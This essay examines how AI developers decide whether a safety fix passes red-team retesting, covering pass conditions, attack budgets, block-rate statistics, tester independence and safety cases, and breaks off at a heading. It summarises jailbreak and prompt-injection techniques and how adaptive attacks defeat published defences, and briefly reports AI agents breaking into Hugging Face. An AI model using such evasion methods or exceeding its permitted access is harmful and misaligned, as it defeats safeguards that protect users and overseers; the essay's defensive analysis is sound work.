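# Red-team independence and the authority to reject an AI safety fix

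## What is decided when a safety fix is accepted

Companies that build AI systems run adversarial tests, in which they deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. They also invite or pay other people to run these tests. A finding is a failure that the tester has documented in enough detail for someone else to reproduce. The developer usually responds to a finding by changing something, and any such change is a fix (also called a "mitigation" in the industry). Someone then has to decide whether the fix is good enough.

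In an invented case, a company does not want its chatbot to help anyone build a bomb. A tester asks for the instructions as dialogue in a stage play, and the chatbot writes a scene in which one character explains the procedure to another. Engineers add a filter that looks for requests combining fiction with explosives. The tester resends the prompt and gets a refusal.

The people accepting the fix know only that one prompt, sent to one version of the system, no longer gets through. Nobody has tried the same request in Portuguese, as a radio script, or as six innocent-looking questions spread over two accounts, or checked whether the system will still help a novelist write a chapter with a bomb in it. It is also possible that nobody checked the original answer, and that the procedure it gave would never have worked.

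The company may still mark the finding as fixed. That one word can stand for four separate decisions:

1. Is the finding real, and is it serious?
2. Does the fix stop the attack that the tester reported?
3. Does the fix stop the wider class of attack?
4. Is the remaining risk acceptable for release?

Evidence can mostly settle the first three questions. The release decision also requires weighing benefits against drawbacks, so two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to release.

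### What the evidence can settle

Deciding whether a finding is real takes more work than it seems to, partly because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-source models on 15,314 prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They switched off the randomness in the models' output so that failures would not be due to chance. An automated classifier picked 6,380 of the 122,512 answers as both unsafe and responsive to the request. The researchers ranked those, read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, throwing out vague and borderline answers. They chose the quota of 50, so it doesn't show how often the models fail. An automated flag is therefore only a possible finding. Judging how serious it is may also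 take someone who knows the subject, such as the chemist in the invented case.

Checking the reported attack is much easier, because it only has to be sent again. A retest is a new round of attacks on the fixed system to find out whether the fix holds, and this replay is the smallest possible retest. Almost anyone can run a replay, including the engineers who built the fix, and the result leaves little room for argument.

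A successful replay implies little about other attacks, because a narrow patch can pass it and still leave close variants, or the underlying weakness, in place. To measure this, Canesse and colleagues generated 19 harmful variants of each jailbreak by paraphrasing it, translating it, or changing its spelling, punctuation or letter case. They then tried four versions of activation steering, a technique that adjusts a model's internal computations while it runs to push it towards refusing. On a small Gemma model from Google, the share of these harmful prompts that the model refused rose from 18.2% to 87.6% with the best method, but only to 58.5% with the weakest. The models tested were mostly small and open, and steering is different from the filters around a commercial chatbot, so the percentages probably don't carry over, but the gap between a prompt and its variants is still a useful finding.

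Canesse and colleagues also used variants that took no account of how each patch worked. A real attacker can study the defence and design around it, which is called an adaptive attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a contest of this kind between AI agents working on ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent submitted a code change. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked; the attacking agent then read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and an outsider attacking a chatbot usually cannot read the patch.

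Accepting a fix also means deciding how wide the "class" is. For software, *P2Patch* (2026) defines this fairly clearly. A new bypass counts against a repair if it exploits the same reported weakness and crosses the same security boundary, even if it uses a different encoding or entry point. Later patches must also block each confirmed bypass. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot because engineers often cannot tell why the model failed. The stage play could belong with other plays, with all fiction, or with every rewording of a request for a bomb. A team that wants to close the finding has an incentive to pick the smallest of these classes, which is one reason to write the pass condition (the results that would count as success or failure) before the retest.

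The evidence is also one-sided, because a single working variant proves that a fix is narrow, but however many attempts fail, the next one may work. In *P2Patch*, "no counterexample found" means only that this search did not find one. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, made the same complaint about military computers after taking part in "tiger teams" that the US Air Force used to test them. One team reported a set of flaws in a system called Multics. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected them all, and the team broke in again through a new flaw that the corrections had created. Replaying the old attacks would have missed it. An honest answer about the wider class therefore states who searched without success and how much time and access they had.

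### The remaining risk, and who judges it

Someone must accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says its members ask whether that risk is acceptable for further training or deployment, given where and how people will use the model. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate residual risk by combining test results with experts' guesses about how many attackers there are and how much time they would spend.

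Suppose a test shows that a determined person can beat the stage-play filter in an afternoon. Given that result, releasing the chatbot might be defensible if the instructions it gives add nothing to what a public library holds, but it probably isn't if they would let an amateur do something that now takes a specialist.

A fix can also make a model less useful to people who mean no harm, and this needs its own test. Canesse and colleagues gave each patched model harmless prompts that resembled the harmful one in wording or structure. On a Llama model from Meta, one steering method lowered the score on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the share of harmless lookalikes that the model answered by 26.3 points. An executive who saw only the exam score would have thought the patch had almost no side effects.

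Three groups can plausibly judge the evidence. The development team built the fix and knows it best. An internal red team consists of employees who attack the company's systems as their job and did not build the fix. Outside testers work for someone else, such as a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a contractor. The Frontier Model Forum says internal teams know how the model works, but warns that organisational bias may give them blind spots; specialist outside firms bring experience from testing several companies' models.

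The practice of separating attackers from planners is older than computing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red team to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems. Separation helps because planners grow comfortable with their own assumptions. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) recommends making a red team independent enough that it does not become subordinate to the programme it challenges, partly to guard against bias and conflicts of interest.

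An executive, rather than any of the three groups, usually decides on release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next, and says the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

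A decent argument for this split is that being good at breaking systems gives nobody special authority over how much risk the public should bear. Likewise, an executive's authority over the release date has no bearing on whether the radio-script version of the prompt still works. The four decisions get confused when the person who wants to release also decides what the evidence shows, or is told "fixed" when the finding was only that the original prompt now fails. Schell noticed a related problem in the Air Force, where staff offices could approve security mechanisms without being liable for later breaches.

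### Kinds of fix

The engineers in the invented case chose a filter, but they had other options.

- Retraining changes the model itself, typically by giving it examples of refusals to imitate or by rewarding it for refusing.
- Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer and can block either one.
- Account enforcement acts on the user, for instance by ending a session or closing an account after repeated attempts at misuse.
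- Product changes alter what the system can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it runs code.
- Restricted access limits a model, or its riskier abilities, to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

Safety training, classifiers and access restrictions can all turn out to be narrow fixes, though they tend to fail in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so a rephrased request may still reach it. Attackers can get past a classifier built on a prompted language model by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Restricting access is blunter, but it doesn't require anyone to guess the wording of the next attack. Schell listed a version of it among his remedies, which was to let only fully cleared people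 use the machine. He acknowledged its drawbacks, including extra equipment and the loss of capabilities that commanders wanted.

### Why a narrow patch is tempting, and when it is reasonable

A narrow patch is quick. Engineers may be able to write a filter rule in a day, whereas retraining can be expensive and may disturb behaviour unrelated to the finding. Everyone can also see that the patch resolves the reported case, since the tester reruns the prompt and gets a refusal. And it barely affects ordinary users, because very few of them ask for a stage play about bomb-making.

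A broader fix can make a model much less useful to its users. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who keep patching new vulnerabilities can end up with a model that refuses legitimate questions, including medical ones. In tests by Canesse and colleagues, the bluntest steering method cut the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the Gemma model answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. With a different method, the same model refused slightly more of the harmful prompts and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones. When developers say they kept a fix narrow to spare their users, a team can therefore test that claim and may find that a better fix was available.

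Sometimes the narrow patch is the right choice. If a working jailbreak is already circulating, blocking it today is better than waiting weeks for a more thorough fix. If the harm is minor, fixing the wider class may not be worth the effort, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not address every risk their red teams identify. The hardest case is a class that nobody knows how to close. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems are like this. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make an image classifier go wrong, for over a decade with little progress. Conventional security has a few such problems too, including Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. In those cases, the industry blocks known exploits, makes new ones harder to carry out, and adds further layers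 of defence.

Schell thought that finding and patching holes achieved little for the effort, because new attackers kept finding new holes and the fixes themselves were likely to contain mistakes. His alternative was a small "security kernel" with a design that engineers could check mathematically. No one has an equivalent for a large language model, so his argument seems weaker as a case against ever patching one. It still holds against treating a series of patches as proof that the system is secure.

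Sinha and colleagues suggest, among other things, that AI red teams record types of weakness separately from individual vulnerabilities, as software security does with its two catalogues. In the stage-play case, the engineers could close the entry for the tester's prompt that same afternoon. The entry for "fiction gets bomb instructions out of the model" would stay open and list whoever accepted the risk in the meantime.

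## Writing the pass condition before the fix is tested

In the stage-play case, the entry for "fiction gets bomb instructions out of the model" is still open, and the engineers want to close it. They could say that they have made the chatbot more robust to fictional framing, but no test result could contradict that. Even if a tester gets through again, the chatbot may still be more robust than it was. A pass condition avoids this by settling in advance what would count as failure. An invented one for the filter might read:

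> The claim covers any conversation of up to 30 messages from one account, in any language or format, in which the user gets usable instructions for building an explosive. It applies to one build of the model with one version of the filter. Two testers who did not work on the fix have 80 hours, the filter's design documents and 300 attack prompts the engineers have never seen. The fix fails if any of the 300 prompts works, or if the testers find another method that works in at least 3 of 10 tries. It also fails if it blocks more than 15 of 500 harmless requests about fiction, chemistry and demolition. A chemist judges which answers are usable.

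Another company could defend different numbers, but each sentence here makes it harder for the engineers to explain away a bad result.

### The class and the system

This condition defines the class by the harm and leaves the technique open. If the engineers had written "fictional framing" instead, they could have passed with a chatbot that refuses playwrights but gives the same instructions to someone posing as a demolition inspector. OpenAI describes a similar approach to testing the sealed-off sandboxes in which its models train. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that the sandbox should keep apart. An engineer can check whether a model did any of these things, whatever technique it used.

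Where the company draws the boundary can change the result greatly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of attacks by Davies's team at the UK government's AI Security Institute on models from most of the leading developers. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to help with a whole class of forbidden requests. On one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse, where developers had concentrated their effort, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer can therefore be right to report strong safeguards even when a user posts a real toxic answer from the same model. Davies thinks this is partly why company documents and social media give such different impressions of how hard jailbreaking is.

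The condition also ties the result to one exact version of the system. A chatbot consists of a model, its standing instructions, the filters around it and the rules for closing accounts, and a company can change some of these in an afternoon without renaming the product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes developers testing safeguards individually, which makes it easier to find the weak one, and together, which can reveal failures among parts that work properly on their own. For the stage-play filter, the company would have to decide whether to leave account bans on during the retest. Turning them off would save testers the hours spent opening new accounts and teach them more about the filter, but they would learn less about the product as users encounter it.

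A company can't repeat an 80-hour retest after every small change, so it also needs a list of the changes that require one. The list should include lowering the filter's sensitivity but not redesigning the send button.

### Hidden attacks and the attack budget

Engineers who can see the test attacks tend to build a fix for those particular attacks, even if they intend a broader one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. MetaSecAlign is a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Its developers reported that 2% of the attacks in a public test set worked. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks aimed at this defence, 96% worked.

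Keeping the 300 prompts hidden only helps if they are of different kinds, because 300 rewordings of the play would mostly test how the filter handles plays. Once a tester shows the engineers a hidden prompt that worked, they can patch the filter against that specific prompt, so the next retest needs a replacement.

The condition needs an attack budget because probably no fix would pass without one. Davies says his team has broken every model it has tried to. A condition that required the filter to be unbreakable would fail good and bad fixes alike, whereas a budget lets the testers judge a fix by how much effort it takes to break. In Davies's talk, an attack that was already public broke one model in about ten minutes, while another model, released six months later, took over seven hours to break. The second model would have passed with a five-hour budget and failed with an eight-hour one.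 Either budget might be defensible, but not if someone chooses it after seeing how long the attack took.

Hours are a crude unit, as Davies admits, and the testers' knowledge and access also matter. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers exactly which defences they face. In one of their experiments, an automated attack on a defence called MELON worked 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the design and 95% when it had full knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, for instance by raising the limit on messages per hour. A company that plans 80 hours of testing but gives the testers only 30 because the release date is close should report that it ran a different test from the one it planned.

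### What a block rate implies

Suppose the filter blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With 500 attempts the chance is over 99%, and one success may be enough if the attacker wants bomb instructions.

The same reasoning can start from a clean test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Fifty clean attempts therefore only support a claim that the success rate is under about 6%. Claiming a rate under 1% takes 300, which is why the invented condition has 300 hidden prompts.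 If the company is willing to tolerate one success, the testers need about 475 attempts to support the same claim.

A pass condition of "under 1%" also gives little protection against repeated attempts. A filter whose true failure rate is just below 1% can pass, but an attacker with 100 attempts would have close to a 63% chance of getting through. Holding that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.05%, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 6,000 test attempts with none getting through.

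Each retest makes a lucky pass more likely. A filter that lets through exactly 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 attempts in a test. If the engineers can make a trivial change and try again with new prompts, they have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. The company should therefore report every round, including the failed ones.

Neither figure covers attacks that people invent after the fix. The 3/n bound applies only to attempts drawn from the same pool as the tested ones, and an attack designed around the filter comes from a different pool. The 2% and the 96% for MetaSecAlign can both be correct, and an attacker will choose the kind of attack that produced the 96%.

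Real attempts aren't independent either. A 99% block rate could mean that every prompt has a one in a hundred chance of working, or that 99 of every 100 prompts never work and the other always does. In the second case, the first person to find a working prompt can post it online for everyone else. The 300 prompts can rule out bad fixes quickly, but the testers need the 80 hours to look for attacks outside the set.

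### Harmless requests, and changes to the condition

A filter that refused every message would pass both attack tests. The limit on blocked harmless requests rules that out, provided that the 500 harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, as in the tests by Canesse and colleagues. Some attacks make the limit hard to meet. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with one that looked like a routine office note telling staff to record calendar changes by deleting a file. They argue that a detector couldn't flag such notes without also flagging many more innocent ones. The measured blocking rate is also only an estimate, so if the filter blocks exactly 15 of the 500 requests, or 3%, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6% at the same 95% level.

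Someone will want to change the condition later, sometimes for good reasons. The chemist may notice that a "harmless" request in the test set is dangerous, or a new kind of attack may appear in public halfway through the retest. A change is most worrying when it turns a fail into a pass after the results are in. A sensible rule would let the engineers and whoever owns the release date propose changes but not approve them, and would require the company to keep the result under the old wording next to the new one. Testers should keep to the agreed condition too, so if they think of a stricter one after the filter has passed, it should apply to the next round.

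### How well people judge their own defences

People who build defences have a poor record of judging how strong those defences are. The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had recently accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradients, which attackers use to find small changes to an image that will cause an error. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then got past thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested.

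Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models, chosen to cover a range of techniques. The original papers on these defences had mostly reported that almost no attacks worked. The team used several kinds of attack. In one, a language model kept rewriting the prompts that had come closest to working. In another, they trained a model by rewarding it for successful attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The results below are from the automated attacks.

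| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned on earlier attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
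| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

Weak tests could have misled an impartial judge too, so this isn't proof that self-assessment is biased. Nasr and colleagues mostly blame the tests, because researchers tend to reuse fixed lists of old prompts or run generic attack programs with little computing power. They even say that the inventor of a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks and missed the weaknesses, which suggests that better methods aren't the whole answer. A builder's own clean result is therefore weak evidence, although builders should keep attacking their own work.

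None of these studies compares an internal red team with outside testers. Several of Nasr's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. This is consistent with the idea that testers need independence from the fix more than from the company.

Published defences also aren't whole deployed systems. Nasr and colleagues tested each of the 12 defences mainly on its own, put no practical limit on computing power, and gave the attacker the detector's confidence score when attacking detectors. A member of the public attacking a commercial chatbot would usually see only a refusal, and might lose the account. Nasr and colleagues do say that stacking more filters leaves the underlying weakness in place. Davies's results better reflect what companies ship. His team still got through every time, but the increase from ten minutes to seven hours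 is a real gain. He credits it much more to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, than to the models getting smarter.

### What a valid rejection contains

Given that record, a red team can say that a better attacker will eventually get through any fix, and it will probably be right. But this applies equally to every fix, so it can't justify rejecting one in particular. A red team that rejects a fix on this basis is making a claim that can never be disproved, just as the engineers did with "more robust".

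A rejection is valid if the testers identify a failure that falls within the agreed class and that someone else can reproduce. For the stage-play filter, the testers would hand over the full conversation, the versions of the model and filter, the number of tries and successes, and the chemist's opinion of the answer. Someone who didn't find the attack would then run it again. Companies already ask for something similar in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says these programmes set a clear scope and have procedures for verifying submissions.

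The rerun needs care because the model's answers vary. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding two or fewer times in ten tries. An engineer who reruns the attack, gets two successes and declares the rejection invalid may just have been lucky. The sensible response is to run it another fifty times.

Attackers will not respect an agreed scope. If the pass condition covers one account and 30 messages, a person who wants bomb instructions will use three accounts and 200 messages. That is a good reason to draw the scope widely and to let the red team argue about it before the retest. If the testers succeed with three accounts, they should report it. The company can then open a new finding, and the person who accepts the residual risk may well decide not to release. But the result doesn't show that the filter failed to do what its builders claimed. If the company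 records it as a failed retest, the engineers will learn that a pass condition can expand after the fact, and they will have a reason to ignore the next one.

A company can abuse this separation by setting a very narrow scope and filing every serious attack as a "new finding". One protection is to count the successful out-of-scope attacks that produced the same harm and report that number beside the verdict. If testers find ten ways to get bomb instructions outside the agreed class of attacks, that class was probably the wrong choice.

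An experienced tester may also strongly suspect that a fix is weak without having found a way to defeat it. That suspicion is a reason to ask for more testing time and a clue about where to use it, but it isn't yet grounds for rejecting the fix.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a testing tool breaks and testing ends before the 80 hours are up. The testers have found no way past the fix, but they haven't tried half of what they planned. If the burden of proof is on the testers, the fix stands, and the developer benefits from bad testing. If it is on the developer, the fix remains unproven until somebody finishes the tests.

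*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release. One way to do this is with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as an organised, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. They trace its use to industries where failures can kill people. For the chatbot, the main claim might be that it gives an amateur no usable help with explosives. The retest supports that claim, as does evidence about how quickly the company closes abusive accounts. The case would also state its assumptions, such as that attackers can't read the filter's code, so that if the code leaks, everyone knows which part of the argument no longer holds.

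The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun to write documents of this kind. It cites an Anthropic report on the Claude 4 safeguards, which explains why the company considered the remaining risk low enough and lists what the company must keep doing to keep them effective.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further. It says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, although OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI wants a second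 team member to write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to answer it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

The dissent matters because the people who write a safety case usually want to go ahead, so the case has the same weakness as the self-assessments that Nasr and colleagues discredited. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's list but doubted that completing all of it would make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about the way it enumerates risks, presumably because a list can only contain risks someone has thought of. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that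 the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They wouldn't require a safety case for a new filter on a chatbot that is already public.

Putting the whole burden of proof on the developer would also let a determined critic demand more evidence forever, because nobody can prove that no attack exists. With a written pass condition, the developer only has to show that the testers did all the agreed work and that the fix met every threshold. After that, anyone who still says the fix doesn't work has to show a case where it fails.

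### Results from before and after the fix

A clean retest can mislead if nobody knows how the system behaved without the fix, so the testers should send the 300 hidden prompts to the old chatbot before switching the filter on. If 240 of them work there and none work afterwards, the filter has made a large difference. If only four worked to begin with, the clean result mostly shows that the prompts were weak. The testers should also send the old chatbot the 500 harmless requests. If it refuses 12 of them and the filtered version refuses 15, most of those refusals are not due to the filter.

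Nasr and colleagues compared defended models with undefended ones. For defences that only changed the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it, even though these defences had looked excellent on old attacks.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the dangerous knowledge underneath the safeguards. It compared four models, all now old, on chemistry questions and on realistic requests for help with chemical weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, scoring 70–75%, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 45% on the chemistry. Refusals alone would have put o1 and Gemini in the same group, although a jailbreak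 of o1 would have given an attacker considerably more.

This was a demonstration of the method, not a formal safety evaluation. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safety filters. Only the developers could have supplied the real figures for the unprotected models. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes access to those models to check companies' claims.

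## Choosing who retests the fix

The pass condition for the stage-play filter requires two testers who did not work on the fix. They could be engineers from another team, members of the company's red team, or employees of an outside firm. These people know different things and have different reasons to hope that the filter passes or fails.

| | Development team | Internal red team | Outside testers |
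|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knows why the chatbot failed and how the filter works | Knows the product and its past failures | Know what the company chooses to share |
| Attack skill | Varies, since attacking is not the team's main job | High, but often in a small group with shared habits | Varies widely, and can be the best available in a specialist field |
| Stake in the result | Wants to close the finding, and has to deal with complaints about false alarms | Has the same employer as the engineers, and may own some of its shares | May want another contract, continued access or a dramatic result |
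| Access | Complete | Usually broad | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Time | Can test within minutes, until the release date | Can start quickly, but has other products to test | Often need a contract first, and leave when it ends |

### The best case for each group

The engineers' case for retesting the fix themselves is stronger than the record of broken defences might suggest. If they know that the filter reads only the user's latest message, they would immediately think of splitting the bomb request across two messages, whereas an outsider might need a day to work that out. They can also try an attack, change the filter and try again within the hour. An outside firm's report might arrive two weeks later and describe a version that no longer exists.

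Engineers also have to deal with the consequences of a filter that blocks too much. If 100,000 people a day ask the chatbot about fiction, chemistry or demolition, a filter that wrongly blocks 3% of them turns away 3,000 people, and some will complain. A tester whose only job is to extract bomb instructions has little reason to care about that. So the engineers should test first, and thoroughly. But they will tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the filter. If they didn't consider then that someone might ask for a radio script, they probably won't think of it during testing either.

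An internal red team knows more about the company's past fixes than a contractor does. Its members may recall that the company fixed a similar problem a year ago and that a later update undid the fix. They can also read design documents that the company would not show an outsider, and they can start without negotiating a contract. But they work every week with the engineers whose fixes they test. A red-teamer who rejects a filter in March may need the same engineers' help in April, which makes it tempting to call a serious bypass an "edge case".

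Outside testers can bring skills that the company lacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team with expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Outsiders may also approach the problem differently. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. An outside verdict can also persuade people who have no reason to trust a company's account of its own filter.

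Time is often the biggest problem for outside researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. The researchers had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

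A company can have more than one group retest a fix, but the benefit depends on how differently they attack. Suppose the internal red team has a 60% chance of finding a bypass that exists, and the outside testers have a 50% chance. If those chances are independent, both groups will miss the bypass 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). If the outsiders use the same tools and prompts, and only find what the red team finds, the two groups together will miss it 40% of the time, the same as the red team alone.

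### Three kinds of independence

People often call a test independent without saying what it is independent of. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking that systems and software do what they should, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. NASA applies the same distinction in its independent verification programme, which it set up in 1993 after the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

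Technical independence means that the people checking a system had no part in building it and form their own understanding of the problem. An AI red team's tools have to be independent too. Suppose an outside firm runs the engineers' test script and uses their automated grader to identify dangerous answers. If the grader doesn't flag bomb instructions in Portuguese, the firm will miss them too, even if its staff have never met the engineers.

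A team has managerial independence if it answers to different managers than the developers do, chooses its own tests and schedule, and can report a bad result without the developers' permission. The stage-play testers would lack it if the head of the chatbot product could move them to another project halfway through the retest or ask for changes to their report before anyone else read it.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development team controls the testing budget. If the product team pays for the 80-hour retest, it can stop paying after 30 hours, perhaps for an innocent reason. Giving staff shares creates a further problem at AI companies, because an internal tester may then lose money when a release slips.

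A team can have one kind of independence and lack the others. An internal red team that invents its own attacks but reports to the head of the product is independent only in the technical sense. A consultancy that runs the company's script has its own managers but depends on the company for its methods and money. A charity funded by grants can be financially independent and still need the company's approval to publish.

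An employee can have a fair amount of managerial independence. Internal auditors in banks, for example, work for the bank but usually report to a committee of its board, so the head of the department they are examining can't simply bury the report. An AI company could treat its red team the same way. The company would still pay the testers, but they wouldn't report to the people whose filter they were attacking.

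All three kinds of independence can help catch a narrow patch. Technical independence affects whether the testers think of the radio script, and the other two affect whether they get time to try it and whether anyone hears about it if it works.

IEEE 1012 allows for compromises, such as having checkers with separate managers and funding work alongside the developers so that they can give feedback quickly. This reduces their technical independence, since people who work together start to share assumptions. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee, face much the same problem.

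### What red-teamers said about their organisations

There isn't much research on how red teams and developers get on in practice. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, held semi-structured interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming or something close to it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to suggest others. Participants were 26 on average, and more than half had under a year's experience. The study's breakdown by employer covers only 15 people: six at technology companies, five university researchers, two at independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects.

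Ren and colleagues found that some red-teamers were marginalised in their organisations, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users could go unnoticed until after release. They attribute such problems to organisational resistance, inertia and what they call "organizational mediocracy". They want companies to do more research on users and to include red teaming throughout development. Earlier involvement would also help with retests. A red team that first sees the stage-play filter a week before release can ask for another rule in the filter, but it's probably too late to ask for retraining.

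Their review of earlier research suggests why relations with builders can be difficult. In one study they cite, organisations treated AI ethics duties as low-status "chores". In another, workers who raised ethical concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. A red-teamer who tells a product team that its filter has failed is in a similar position, though neither study was about rejecting a safety fix.

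This is useful evidence that organisational problems occur, but a small sample of mostly inexperienced people can't show how common they are. Ren and colleagues also didn't compare how many narrow patches different kinds of judge let through. Someone could run that comparison by giving an internal team and an outside team the same fixes, some deliberately narrow, and counting which ones each team accepted.

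### Proposals for outside audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to check the safety claims of leading AI companies. They define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues equate the first level with the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and consider the top two infeasible for now.

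A first-level audit might establish whether one version of the stage-play filter resists attack. A second-level audit looks more broadly at the company and might reveal a habit of closing findings after replaying the original prompt, which could matter more than any single bad filter.

Several of their suggestions correspond to the three kinds of independence. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria and would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An audit finding would lapse automatically when a key assumption stopped holding.

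Nobody has shown that these proposals would stop more bad fixes. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that do this kind of assessment and could get more work if companies accepted the argument. That isn't a reason to dismiss the argument, but it deserves as much scrutiny as an engineer's view that the filter works.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, focuses on evaluators who work inside companies. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate problems. Quarterly reports could reveal a pattern of weak fixes, but they would be too slow for a decision about a single filter, which engineers may change three times before the next report. The evaluators would also need a way to give a verdict within days.

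### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

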